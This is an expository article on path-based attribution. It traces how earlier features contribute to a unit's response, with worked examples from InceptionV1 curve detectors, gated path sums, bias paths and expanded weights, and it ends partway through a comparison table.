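# Path-based attribution: from InceptionV1 circuits to circuit tracing in transformers

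## What is being traced, and in which network

Path-based attribution is a way of explaining why a unit deep inside a neural network responded to a particular input. It works backwards from that unit through the network's connections, assigning shares of the response to features in the previous layer, then to the features that feed into those, and so on towards the input. Each chain of connections from an earlier feature to the unit is a path. Researchers developed the method between 2018 and 2021 on InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into a thousand categories. Researchers now use the same arithmetic to study transformers, the networks behind current language models.

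Many of the photographs that most excite unit 379 in InceptionV1's layer mixed3b are of clocks, so the unit could be a clock detector, or it could respond to something that clocks happen to contain. It returns a single number for a whole patch of the image, which doesn't show which part of the patch was responsible. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) computed how much every unit in the preceding layer, mixed3a, had added to or subtracted from the response to each photograph, and rendered those contributions as a picture. The pictures showed curves. Clocks excite the unit because they contain curved edges of the right orientation.

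Put generally: a unit fired on this image, so which earlier features made it fire, and through which connections?

### How a convolutional unit computes its response

A convolutional network processes an image in layers. The first layer receives a grid of pixels, each with a red, green and blue value, and every later layer receives the grid of numbers that the previous layer produced. A layer runs the same small detectors at every position, and each detector is a channel. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) describes a layer's output as a cube of numbers, with two axes for position in the image and a third for the channel. It uses "neuron" for a single cell of the cube, which is one detector at one position. Most of the later work on InceptionV1 uses "neuron" or "unit" for the whole channel, so 3b:379 means channel 379 of mixed3b at any position.

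A unit has a weight for each channel of the layer below at each position in a small window, and one further number, the bias. To respond at position *p*, unit *j* multiplies every activation in its window by the matching weight, sums the products and adds the bias:

$$z_j(p) = b_j + \sum_i \sum_d w_{ij}(d)\, a_i(p+d)$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of channel *i* in the layer below, and *d* runs over the offsets in the window, 25 of them if the window is five by five. The sum $z_j$ is the preactivation. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, then sets negative sums to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, which gives the activation $a_j = \max(0, z_j)$. The earlier unit excites the later one if the weight between them is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative. Setting negative sums to zero matters a good deal in practice. For example, unit 3b:379 has an average preactivation of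 about −200 and fires in only 11% of cases.

The gradient of one quantity with respect to another is the rate at which the first changes as the second rises slightly. Training uses gradients to adjust the weights, and interpretability researchers compute them on the trained network to find how strongly a unit would respond to a small change in a pixel or an earlier unit. Ablation is a blunter method in which the researcher sets a unit to zero, or to another reference value, runs the network again and records what changes downstream. *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (Olah, 2020) reports that removing a unit for right-facing heads with necks caused the network to misclassify animals that faced right. Ablation changes the network, while a gradient is computed on the network as it stands, so the two methods can give different results.

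### InceptionV1

Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) designed InceptionV1 for that year's ImageNet image recognition competition and described it in *Going deeper with convolutions*. They entered it as GoogLeNet, and both names are still used. The network takes images of 224 by 224 pixels and has 22 layers with weights. It has about 6.8 million weights in total, a twelfth as many as the network that won in 2012.

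The network starts with three ordinary convolutional layers (conv2d0, conv2d1 and conv2d2), followed by nine compound blocks (mixed3a and mixed3b, mixed4a to mixed4e, and mixed5a and mixed5b). Between the numbered groups, a pooling step halves the resolution of the grid by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. The maps are therefore 28 positions wide in the mixed3 blocks and only 7 in the mixed5 blocks, while the number of channels grows from 256 in mixed3a to 1,024 in mixed5b.

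Inside each block the computation splits into four parallel branches. Three apply convolutions with windows of 1x1 (a single position), 3x3 and 5x5, and the fourth pools first and then applies a 1x1 convolution. The block concatenates the channels from all four branches, which in mixed3a number 64, 128, 32 and 32, and passes them on. This design lets the network process its input at several scales at once, but large windows over many channels require a lot of computation. Szegedy and colleagues therefore put a bottleneck before the larger convolutions, a 1x1 layer that greatly reduces the number of channels. In the 5x5 branch of mixed3b, which contains the curve detectors, the bottleneck reduces 256 channels to 32, so each of the 96 units that follow needs 800 weights for its window instead of 6,400.

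Bottlenecks complicate the tracing because so much information passes through so few channels that the individual channels are hard to interpret, as Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) note in *Visualizing Weights*. Researchers usually skip the bottleneck by multiplying the 1x1 weights by the 5x5 weights and treating the product as a single direct connection from mixed3a to mixed3b. This multiplication ignores the bottleneck's own ReLU. When Cammarata and colleagues describe the preactivation of a curve detector as a linear function of mixed3a, the description is exact only if that ReLU is ignored, so even the shortest step back in this network can involve an approximation.

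Olah put the size of the network at roughly 10,000 neurons. The published channel counts are lower, at 5,808 for the twelve main layers plus 1,472 for the bottlenecks inside the blocks, but either total is small enough for a group of people to go through by hand. By 2020, Olah's team thought they understood about 3,000 neurons quite well, with about 80% coverage in early vision. The first five layers, conv2d0 to mixed3b, have only 1,056 neurons.

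Besides its size, GoogLeNet had the advantage of neurons that "seem unusually semantically meaningful". *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* gives this as the reason for choosing the network, and adds that the cause was still under investigation. Researchers therefore built their methods on a network they had picked for being easy to interpret, which may limit how far the results generalise. There is some evidence that GoogLeNet is not an exception. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) reports curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and a residual network as well, all image classifiers with different architectures. The paper calls this evidence anecdotal, and it concerns simple features from early layers, where one would most expect different networks to agree.

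### Finding out what a unit responds to

A path through unlabelled units explains very little. A reader who learns only that channel 379 fired because channels 12 and 40 did still needs to know what those channels detect. Researchers usually labelled InceptionV1's units using feature visualization, a technique described in *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017). The researcher starts with an image of random noise, computes the gradient of a unit's activation with respect to every pixel, changes the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats this many times. The objective can be the unit's response at one position or over the whole channel, and most published pictures use the channel.

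Everything in the finished image is there because it made the unit fire more. This is an advantage over collecting photographs that excite the unit, since photographs also contain things that merely accompany the cause, as the clocks do. Without constraints, however, the method produces images full of fine noise that excites the unit strongly but appears in no natural photograph. Researchers suppress this noise by penalising fine-grained variation, or by jittering, rotating and rescaling the image between steps so that only robust patterns survive.

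A clear optimised image can still mislead readers about what a unit detects. For unit 143 of mixed4a, simple optimisation produced an image with eyes and downward curves, which suggested the top of a dog's head. When the researchers generated several images at once and rewarded differences between them, some images had no eyes and one had an upward curve. The unit responded mostly to fur texture. It was also activated by a photograph of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

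Some neurons can't be given a single label because they are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things. Unit 55 of mixed4e, for example, responds to cat faces, fronts of cars and cat legs, and Olah and colleagues found no property that all three share. Polysemanticity is a serious obstacle to tracing paths. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 possible relations, which can't be told apart from the weight alone. One proposed cause of polysemanticity is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons.

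### Circuits, activations, weights and attributions

Once the units are labeled, we can interpret the connections between them. Olah and colleagues define a circuit as a subgraph of the network. Its nodes are features, which may be single neurons or directions (weighted combinations of neurons in one layer), and its edges are the weights between features in adjacent layers. In a convolutional network, an edge is a small grid of weights, one for each relative position, so it also shows where the earlier feature has to appear. For example, a unit in mixed4c detects cars, with positive weights from window detectors in the upper part of its view and from wheel detectors in the lower part.

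Circuits can span several layers. Olah and colleagues describe a dog-head circuit in which two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right, run in parallel over three layers and inhibit each other. Later units then take input from both. More direct routes also lead from parts of the head to the later detectors. Diagrams of most published circuits are similarly incomplete, because they show the strongest connections and omit many small weights whose combined importance nobody had measured.

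A circuit describes the network regardless of which image it is processing. Explaining a single response takes more than a circuit, and it helps to distinguish three quantities that researchers display in similar ways. Activations show which units fired, weights show how units connect, and attributions show what contributed to a given response on a given input. For a direct connection, the attribution is the source unit's activation times the connection's weight.

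If a hedge hides the wheels in a photograph of a car, the window detectors have high activations and the wheel detectors have none. The weight from wheels to the car unit is the same for every image, but here the attribution comes from the windows, with none from the wheels. A diagram of the weights alone would give the wrong explanation for this photograph. A list of activations would be no better, since it would include leaf detectors, which may have no connection to the car unit.

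*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* similarly distinguishes activations, which show what the network detected, from attributions, which show what caused its present behaviour, and gradients, which show what would change that behaviour. In the hedge example, the wheel detectors have zero attribution, but the gradient from them is large because the car unit would have responded more strongly if wheels had been visible. The article, published in 2018, reports no clear right answer among the attribution methods then available and suggests that all of them may have been somewhat wrong. Most of the difficulty comes from nonlinear steps, so a single weighted sum is the safest place to start.

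### Two meanings of "path"

Outside this line of work, "path" in the attribution literature usually refers to something else. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced integrated gradients, a method for dividing a network's output among its input features, such as pixels. It compares the actual input *x* with a neutral baseline *x′*, often a black image, and follows the straight line from one to the other. The credit for input feature *i* is

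$$(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

where *F* is the network's output. The path here is a series of blended images, from black to the full photograph, and the method adds up gradients along the way.

The baseline fixes a weakness of plain gradients. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of the network $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ with baseline 0 and input 2. The output rises from 0 to 1 but stops rising at *x* = 1, so the gradient at the input is zero and a plain gradient gives *x* no credit. Along the line from 0 to 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. Its average of one half, times the distance of 2, gives the full credit of 1. Other paths between the baseline and the input divide the credit differently, and these techniques are called "path methods". *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain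 Deep Networks* (2025) still uses "path-based" for versions of integrated gradients that replace the straight line with another path.

The two kinds of path are used to answer different questions. Sundararajan and colleagues based integrated gradients partly on the principle that two networks that compute the same function must receive identical attributions, even if their internal connections differ. A chain of units through successive layers describes those connections, so two networks could have the same outputs and integrated gradients but quite different chains.

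"Path tracing" in this second sense describes a practice more than a named method. Olah and colleagues imagined spending thousands of hours "tracing through every neuron and its connections", and Cammarata and colleagues chose curve detectors partly because one can "follow every string of neurons back to the input". The InceptionV1 articles use other technical terms: "attribution" for explaining a response to one image, "circuits" for features and the weights between them, and "expanded weights" for multiplying through intermediate layers to connect units further apart.

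## One layer back: activation times weight

A unit's preactivation is a sum, so the most direct explanation of a response is a list of the terms in that sum. For unit *j* at position *p*, channel *i* at offset *d* in the window contributes

$$A_{ij}(d) = w_{ij}(d)\, a_i(p+d)$$

and the preactivation is the bias plus all the contributions. Each contribution is exact. The network computes every one of them on its way to the preactivation, and the researcher only has to record them before adding them up.

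Suppose a unit has three sources in the layer below and a bias of −1:

| | Activation | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Source 2 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Source 3 | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Bias | | | −1 |
| Preactivation | | | 2.5 |

The sum is positive, so the unit's activation is also 2.5. Source 3 is the most active of the three but contributes half as much as source 1 because its weight is smaller. Source 2 is also active, but it lowers the sum. ReLU activations are never negative, so a negative contribution over a direct connection always comes from a negative weight.

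Ranking units by activation can therefore misrepresent what drove a response. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) measured how much the hidden channels of ResNet-50, another image classifier, contributed to its output on 50,000 photographs. In every layer they examined, fewer channels accounted for most of the contribution than for most of the activation. A strongly active channel could also lower the predicted class's score.

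One source can contribute more than the total, so contributions don't work like percentages. In this example, source 1 contributes 3, but source 2's contribution and the bias are negative, and the total is only 2.5. The bias belongs to no source and acts as a threshold. Here the sources have to add up to more than 1 before the unit fires.

The list accounts for the preactivation, which can change by a different amount than the activation. If we set source 1 to zero, the preactivation drops by 3, to −0.5, but the activation drops by only 2.5 because it can't go below zero. Preactivations are also useful for units that don't fire. With a bias of −4, the same three contributions would give a preactivation of −0.5, and the list would still show what brought the unit close to firing.

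In InceptionV1 the lists are much longer, with 6,400 contributions to each response of a curve detector in mixed3b if we skip the bottleneck layer. Because these contributions are terms of one sum, researchers can group them in any way. They can add over positions to get a total for each channel, over channels to get a total for each position, or over a family of similar units. But contributions can cancel, so a channel that contributes 4 on the left of the window and −4 on the right has the same total, zero, as a channel that never fired.

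The best grouping is not always obvious. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) trained a method that looks for small groups of directions instead of single ones, and found one group in InceptionV1 that stayed active for curves of every orientation. They argue that the individual curve neurons read from this one continuous structure. If they are right, a list that ranks curve channels separately divides one source's contribution among several entries. Each entry is still exact, but the total for the curve family may be more informative.

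### Other methods, same answer

In a weighted sum, the gradient of the preactivation with respect to a source's activation is simply the weight:

$$\frac{\partial z_j}{\partial a_i} = w_{ij} \quad\Rightarrow\quad a_i\,\frac{\partial z_j}{\partial a_i} = w_{ij}\,a_i$$

Gradient times activation therefore gives the same list as weight times activation. Researchers often compute the gradient version because machine learning software supplies gradients automatically. As *Visualizing Weights* notes, using gradients also means they don't have to find out how an unfamiliar model stores its weights. The formula has several names. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), which compares such methods on language models, points out that researchers in that field rediscovered gradient times input and called it attribution patching.

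Most of the well-known alternatives also agree here. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) proved that five methods give identical results in a linear model when the baseline is zero: gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion (which sets one input to zero and measures the change), and two methods that pass credit backwards layer by layer.

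In the example, occluding source 1 lowers the preactivation from 2.5 to −0.5, a difference of 3. Integrated gradients averages the gradient as source 1 rises from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1.5 throughout, so the attribution is 1.5 times 2, which is also 3.

Ancona and colleagues also proved that a model must be linear for the contributions of the inputs in every group to add up to the effect of removing that group. Removing sources 1 and 3 together lowers the preactivation by 4.5, which is 3 plus 1.5. The effects on the activation after the ReLU don't add up. It falls by 2.5 when source 1 is removed, by 1.5 when source 3 is removed, and by 2.5 when both are removed. The choice of attribution method makes no difference for a single step back from a preactivation, though it matters a great deal for a whole network.

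### What the zero baseline means

Multiplying by the activation turns a rate of change into a comparison with an activation of zero. Ancona and colleagues illustrate this with a model that predicts someone's capital in ten years as 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another. The gradient is larger for the second investment, so an extra dollar earns far more there. But if the person has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first contributes $105,000 of the final capital and the second only $10,000. Both contributions are measured against having invested nothing.

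Activation times weight involves the same comparison. The contribution $w_{ij}a_i$ equals $w_{ij}(a_i - 0)$, the actual preactivation minus what it would be with the source at zero. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) describes gradient times input as a first-order Taylor attribution with a baseline of zero. This method approximates the function with a straight line that matches it at the current input, then uses the line to estimate the change from zero. Here the function is the preactivation, which is already linear in the source activation, so the estimate is exact.

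For pixels, zero is largely a matter of convention. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, built two handwritten-digit classifiers. One took pixel values from 0 to 1, and the other took values from −1 to 0, with its first-layer biases adjusted to cancel the shift. The two networks had the same weights, gradients and predictions, but gradient times input produced different heatmaps for them.

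We can do the same to the three-source unit by adding 1 to every activation and lowering the bias from −1 to −2. The preactivation is still 2.5, but the contributions change from 3, −1 and 1.5 to 4.5, −2 and 2.

This problem affects hidden ReLU units less, because the ReLU fixes where zero is. A value of zero means the unit's preactivation didn't rise above its threshold, which is a reasonable sign that the feature is absent. A black pixel, by contrast, may be an important part of the picture. This is one reason to trust attribution between hidden layers more than attribution to pixels.

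However, a zero baseline assigns no contribution to an inactive source. Suppose the unit had a fourth source with a weight of −2, which usually has an activation of 1 but is inactive on this image. Its contribution is zero. Yet compared with a typical image, its inactivity raised the preactivation by 2, and may be the main reason the unit fired here and not elsewhere. To capture this effect, a researcher can subtract each source's average activation instead of zero. Both lists of contributions are exact, but the first measures them relative to zero activation and the second relative to average activation.

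### From pixels to hidden layers

Much of the earlier work on attribution traced the predicted class back to the pixels, usually producing a saliency map, a heatmap of the pixels that most affected the classification. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* objects that a pixel's meaning depends heavily on the pixels around it and doesn't survive simple changes in brightness or contrast, and that a traditional map covers only one class at a time. Olah's team instead attributed the classification to units in hidden layers, and used feature visualizations to show what those units detect. A researcher can then ask whether a floppy ear at a certain position mattered for the label "Labrador retriever".

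The article divides a layer's activations in two ways. Spatial attribution combines all the channels at one position and shows which parts of the image supported a class. Channel attribution combines all the positions of one channel and shows which detectors supported the class. Both also work between two hidden layers. In the article's interactive diagrams, clicking on a channel shows the channels in lower layers that contributed most to it and the channels in higher layers that it supports most.

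One view shows that floppy ears mattered and the other that the left side of the image mattered, but neither shows that floppy ears on the left did. Listing every neuron at every position would show this, but there are tens of thousands of neurons. As a compromise, the team sorted them into a few groups that tend to fire together on the image.

"The Building Blocks of Interpretability" splits the activations of mixed4d into six groups for a photograph of a dog and a cat. The two leftmost groups each raised the "Labrador retriever" score by about 3.75 and slightly lowered the "tiger cat" score. The rightmost group lowered the Labrador score by 2.1 and raised the tiger cat score by 0.8.

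These figures are estimates, unlike the contributions in the three-source example. Several layers of ReLUs and pooling lie between mixed4d and the class scores, and the team approximated all of them as linear. They multiplied each activation by the rate at which the score rises with it, but that rate may hold only for small changes.

Max pooling caused particular trouble because it sends the whole gradient to the largest value in each neighbourhood. If two neighbouring activations are 4.0 and 3.9, the first gets all the credit, but a tiny change in the image could give it to the second instead. This produced noise and checkerboard patterns in the spatial maps. Olah's team divided the gradient in proportion to activation, which gives the two neighbours nearly equal shares, and cancelled out the checkerboards. The maps became easier to read but no longer showed the network's true gradient.

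Also in 2018, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan at Google extended attribution to hidden units. Their paper, *How Important Is a Neuron?*, defined the conductance of a hidden unit as the flow of attribution through it, from the network's prediction back to the input.

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* acknowledges that interactions between inputs might make the idea of attribution unsound for some functions. It says attribution between adjacent layers is "on firm grounding" because the mapping between them is essentially linear. For layers further apart, it cites the team's experience that attribution from the output to high-level features is much more consistent than attribution to the input.

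Independent work gives some support to this caution about long distances. Ancona and colleagues found that gradient-based methods were poor at predicting whether a pixel raised or lowered the output of Inception V3, a successor of InceptionV1. Melander and colleagues described activation times gradient as prone to noise and used integrated gradients as their standard method.

### Correlated inputs

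The same passage of the 2018 article mentions possible "technicalities about correlated inputs", which deserve more attention than it gives them. *Learning how to explain neural networks* (Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues, 2017) argues that weight times input can mislead even when the model is linear.

In their example, a model has to recover a signal from two inputs. The first input is the signal plus a disturbance, which they call the distractor, and the second is only the distractor. The best weights are 1 and −1, since subtracting the second input from the first leaves the signal. If the signal is 0.5 and the distractor is 2, the inputs are 2.5 and 2, and the output is 0.5. The contributions are 2.5 and −2, so the second input looks like strong evidence against the signal even though it contains no information about it.

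Kindermans and colleagues would give the first input a contribution of 0.5 and the second zero. They also looked for the problem in a real network, the image classifier VGG16, by comparing each neuron's weights with a direction learned from data. The learned direction captured more of the information in the neuron's input. They concluded that such networks are largely like their example, with many weights serving to cancel distractors.

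The contributions of 2.5 and −2 correctly describe what the model computed, and changing the second input would change the output. However, they are a poor guide to which parts of the input carried the relevant information. Researchers who trace circuits mostly want a description of the computation, so the objection doesn't undermine the method, but it does affect how they should interpret negative contributions. A source with a negative contribution lowered the sum, but its role may have been to remove something that several sources had in common.

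### Why unit 3b:379 fired

Cammarata and colleagues used this one-step formula to make the pictures that revealed curves in photographs of clocks. They multiplied the activations of mixed3a by the weights of unit 3b:379. The result, which they call the attribution tensor, is a three-dimensional array with one entry for each channel at each position in the window.

They rendered the array by changing the objective of feature visualization. Instead of exciting a single unit, the image *x* had to excite all the mixed3a units, with each unit counting in proportion to the size of its contribution on the original photograph:

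$$\max_x \sum_i \sum_d \left|A_{ij}(d)\right|\, a_i(p+d;\,x)$$

The contributions $A_{ij}(d)$ stay fixed while *x* changes. Cammarata and colleagues took absolute values so that the picture would include features that inhibited the unit as well as features that excited it, but the picture doesn't distinguish between the two. A curve in the picture could have lowered the response, for example because it had the wrong orientation.

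They also compared the unit with human judgement. Cammarata labelled more than 800 photographs by hand without seeing how strongly the unit had responded to them. The sample contained a fixed number of photographs from each range of 100 on the activation scale, because a purely random sample would have contained almost no strong responses. There were four labels:

- a curve close to the unit's preferred orientation, crossing most of the image
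- an imperfect curve, for example one that is too flat or has an angle in it
- an unrelated image with no curve
- an opposing curve, more than 45 degrees away from the preferred orientation

The labels matched the activations well, and different labels fell into clearly separate ranges. But the unit also activated on many photographs in which Cammarata had found no suitable curve. When the team rendered the attributions for these photographs, they found faint curves in many of them. After looking at hundreds of curves, Cammarata had started to see afterimages and could no longer tell faint curves from illusions. The team suggests that the unit was better than a person at detecting curves in these cases.

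This is good evidence that some of the apparent errors were in the labels, but it is a weaker measure of the unit's accuracy. The team doesn't report how many of the photographs contained faint curves, and the corrections concern cases where the unit fired and the human label disagreed. A fair test would also look for faint curves that the unit missed.

Judging the unit over the whole dataset is harder because it seldom fires, and usually only weakly when it does. Stronger responses are exponentially rarer. So many images produce a weak response or none that most of those classified as curves appear to be among them, although the team thinks this is at least partly due to labelling errors. For this reason, they didn't calculate what share of all curves the unit detects.

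They instead weighted each level of activation by how often it occurs, which gives its contribution to the unit's expected value. On this measure, an activation of 1,000 that occurs once in 10,000 cases counts as much as an activation of 10 that occurs once in 100. Curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the total. The other 45% came from other images, which the team attributes to labelling errors and to noisy images that caused the unit to misfire. The faint curves suggest that 55% is too low, but without a count it is unclear by how much.

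The evidence on clocks is stronger. A feature that often appears alongside curves but has no connection to 3b:379 contributes nothing to the sum, so the attributions can separate a clock's rim from its numerals. The team also tested the unit on artificial drawings of curves, with no clock or other object around them. Some of these raised its activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs, so the unit doesn't need a clock to activate.

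Clocks may still have influenced what the unit learned. Curve detectors respond to small lines perpendicular to the curve as well as to the curve itself, an effect that Cammarata and colleagues call combing. One possible explanation is that many curves in the modern world have such lines, like the marks around a clock face or the spokes of a wheel. The team lists several other explanations and favours none. If this one is correct, the network has learned to use the marks on a clock face as a correlate of curves, and attribution will rightly include them.

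Going back one layer also doesn't show what the units in mixed3a were responding to. The rim of the clock appears in the picture because some of those units fired, but they might have been responding to something other than a curve. Finding out requires going back another layer, and every path from there to 3b:379 passes through the ReLUs of mixed3a.

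## Several layers back: summing over paths

Without the ReLUs, going back two layers would be no harder than going back one. Each unit in the middle layer would be a weighted sum of earlier units, the target would be a weighted sum of those sums, and multiplying the weights would give every earlier unit's contribution on any image. But a ReLU replaces negative sums with zero, and which sums are negative depends on the image.

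On a single image, a ReLU does something simple. Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2020), in *Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel*, write its output as the preactivation times a gate, which is either on (1) or off (0):

$$a_j = g_j\, z_j, \qquad g_j = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } z_j > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

After the network has processed the image, a researcher can read off every gate, and everything else is multiplication and addition. For a target *T* two layers above a source *s*, leaving out biases and positions, this gives

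$$z_T = \sum_j w_{jT}\, g_j\, z_j = \sum_s a_s \sum_j w_{sj}\, g_j\, w_{jT}$$

Each middle unit *j* provides one path from *s* to *T*, so the inner sum is a sum over paths. The same substitution works through any number of layers. The contribution of *s* to *T* is its activation times the sum, over all paths between them, of the product of the weights and gates on each path:

$$C_{s \to T} = a_s \sum_{\pi:\, s \to T} \;\prod_{e \in \pi} w_e \prod_{u \in \pi} g_u$$

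Here *e* runs over the connections in path *π*, and *u* over the units strictly between *s* and *T*.

Suppose the source has an activation of 2 and reaches the target through three middle units. Other sources also feed these units, and on this image they switch the second unit on and the third off.

| Path | First weight | Gate | Second weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through unit 1 | 1 | on | 2 | 4 |
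| Through unit 2 | −1 | on | −1 | 2 |
| Through unit 3 | 3 | off | −2 | 0 |
| Total | | | | 6 |

The second path has two negative weights but a positive contribution, because the source inhibited a unit that would otherwise have inhibited the target. Over a direct connection, a contribution can be positive only if the weight is positive. The third path has the largest weights but contributes nothing because its gate is off. If the gate had been on, the path would have contributed −12 and the total would have been −6.

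A path contributes nothing if any of its gates is off. Lakshminarayanan and Singh call a path active if all its gates are on, and the active paths together form the part of the network that produced this response. Another photograph turns on different gates, so its response comes from a different part of the network, although the weights are the same.

The contributions of all the units in one layer, plus the biases, add up exactly to the target's preactivation. Units from different layers need separate lists, because the contribution of a mixed3a unit already includes whatever conv2d2 passed through it. Adding the contributions from both layers would count that signal twice.

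Products of weights along a path also have an advantage over single weights, whose sizes are partly arbitrary. We can double all the weights and the bias that feed a ReLU unit, halve all the weights that lead out of it, and leave the network's output unchanged. The doubling and halving cancel when we multiply a weight into the unit by a weight out of it. As Lebeurrier, Vayer and Gribonval (2026) point out in *Path-conditioned training*, this rescaling therefore leaves every product along a complete path unchanged.

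### Where the biases go

One layer back, there was a single bias to account for, but further back every middle unit has its own. Each of these biases reaches the target along the same connections as the rest of its unit's signal. *A path-norm toolkit for modern networks* (Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues, 2023) treats each bias as the start of an additional path, which begins at a hidden unit with the bias in place of an input.

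Lebeurrier and colleagues give the smallest possible example, a network with one hidden unit that computes $u\,\mathrm{ReLU}(vx + w)$. It has two paths, one from the input with the product *uv* and one from the bias with the product *uw*. If *u* = 2, *v* = 3, *w* = −1 and *x* = 1, the hidden unit has a preactivation of 2 and the output is 4. The input path contributes 6 and the bias path contributes −2. If *x* is 0, the unit switches off and both paths contribute nothing. So the biases' total contribution differs between images, even though the biases are fixed.

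In *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019), Srinivas and Fleuret showed that in a ReLU network without biases, gradient times input, summed over all inputs, equals the output exactly. If the network has biases, the sum must also include each bias times the gradient of the output with respect to it. They displayed these bias terms as heatmaps for the image classifier VGG-16. No single hidden layer's map outlined the object well, but combining them all with the input gradient did, which suggests that the bias terms carry information about the image and shouldn't be dropped as a constant.

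*Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) describes a simple way to get the total contribution of the biases without tracing each one separately. The method freezes the gates in the states they took for the image and feeds the frozen network an input of zeros. The output is the biases' total contribution. In a numerical check, the bias terms accounted for the remainder to within $10^{-15}$, which is rounding error.

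### How many paths there are

A fully connected network with $d_{\text{in}}$ inputs, one output and $d-1$ hidden layers of *w* units has $d_{\text{in}}\,w^{d-1}$ paths, so every further layer multiplies the number by *w*. Two inputs and two hidden layers of three units already give 18. Lebeurrier and colleagues counted the paths from pixels to class scores in several networks, for colour images of only 32 by 32 pixels:

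| Network | Parameters | Paths |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, three hidden layers of 500 | 2.0 million | 3.84 × 10¹² |
| ResNet-18 | 11.7 million | 2.24 × 10⁵³ |
| VGG-16 | 138.4 million | 5.89 × 10⁵⁴ |
| ResNet-50 | 25.6 million | 2.64 × 10¹³⁶ |

ResNet-50 has less than a fifth of VGG-16's parameters but vastly more paths, because depth matters much more than size.

The number of paths is large even between nearby layers. In InceptionV1, the channel counts that Szegedy and colleagues published imply 412,672 paths from one channel of conv2d2 to one curve detector in mixed3b, not counting different window positions separately. There are 12,896 paths through the branches of mixed3a, and each splits into 32, one for each channel of the bottleneck in mixed3b.

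We can sum over the paths without listing them. Lebeurrier and colleagues counted paths by setting every parameter to 1 and running the network once, so that each path had a product of 1 and the output was the number of paths. A gradient does the same for the real weights, starting from the target. Each unit directly below the target receives the weight of its connection times its own gate. Each unit in the next layer down adds up what it receives from all the units above it and multiplies by its own gate, and this repeats down to the source. The value that arrives at the source, before we apply the source's own gate, is the sum over all paths. In the three-path example, the middle units receive 2, −1 and 0, and the source receives 1 × 2 + (−1) × (−1) + 3 × 0 = 3. Multiplying by the source's activation of 2 gives the contribution of 6. For the fully connected network above, a backward pass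 uses each of about two million weights once and covers trillions of paths.

The gradient gives only the total, so a source with a total of zero may have no active paths or may have strong paths that cancel. Finding the individual paths that matter also requires choosing what to leave out.

Max pooling fits into the same formula. Gonon and colleagues give each connection into a pooling unit a gate that is on only if that connection carries the largest value. If values tie, only the first one in a fixed order has its gate on. Their proof that the sum over paths is exact covers Inception networks, including their pooling layers and biases. Max pooling is still sensitive to tiny changes in the image, even though the sum is exact.

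### Expanded weights

The gated sum explains one response to one image. A researcher who wants to know how a unit works in general would rather have a single number for the connection between two distant units, just as a weight is a single number for two adjacent ones. *Visualizing Weights* calls such numbers expanded weights. They are the result of multiplying the weights of successive layers while ignoring the nonlinearities between them:

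$$E_{sT}(d) = \sum_j \sum_{d'} w_{sj}(d - d')\, w_{jT}(d')$$

The offsets *d* and *d′* are positions in the windows, so the result is again a small grid of weights, with a window larger than either original. For example, a 3x3 window followed by a 5x5 window gives a 7x7 window.

In terms of the path sum, expanded weights set every gate to 1. Researchers compute them by replacing each nonlinear step in the model with the closest linear one and taking the gradient of the target with respect to the earlier layer. With no gates left, this gradient is the same for every image. If the ReLUs stay in place, the same code gives the exact weights for the image in question. The two kinds of tracing therefore differ only in whether the gates come from an image or are all assumed to be on. (Transformer researchers multiply weights in a similar way, to get what they call virtual weights.)

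Expanded weights help explain unit 208 of mixed3b, which detects black and white in the centre of its view. Its five strongest connections from the previous layer, mixed3a, come from units that distinguish black and white from colour. This is accurate, but it only moves the question of how the network recognises a lack of colour back one layer. The eighteen strongest expanded weights from conv2d2, taken together, show that the unit detects the absence of colour in the centre. This simple pattern is the sum of dozens of separate connections and isn't visible in either layer of weights alone.

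The intermediate step is a good test of how much the missing gates matter. Nearly all the large weights into the black-and-white detector in mixed3a are negative and come from colour detectors. *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes the unit as roughly computing "NOT(color_feature_1 OR color_feature_2 OR ...)". In a simplified version with invented numbers, the detector has a bias of 5 and two colour inputs, each with a weight of −3, and it excites the centre unit with a weight of 1. The expanded weight from each colour to the centre unit is then −3.

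| Colour 1 | Colour 2 | Detector's activation | Colours' contribution, with gates | Colours' contribution, from expanded weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | −3 | −3 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −6 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | −12 |

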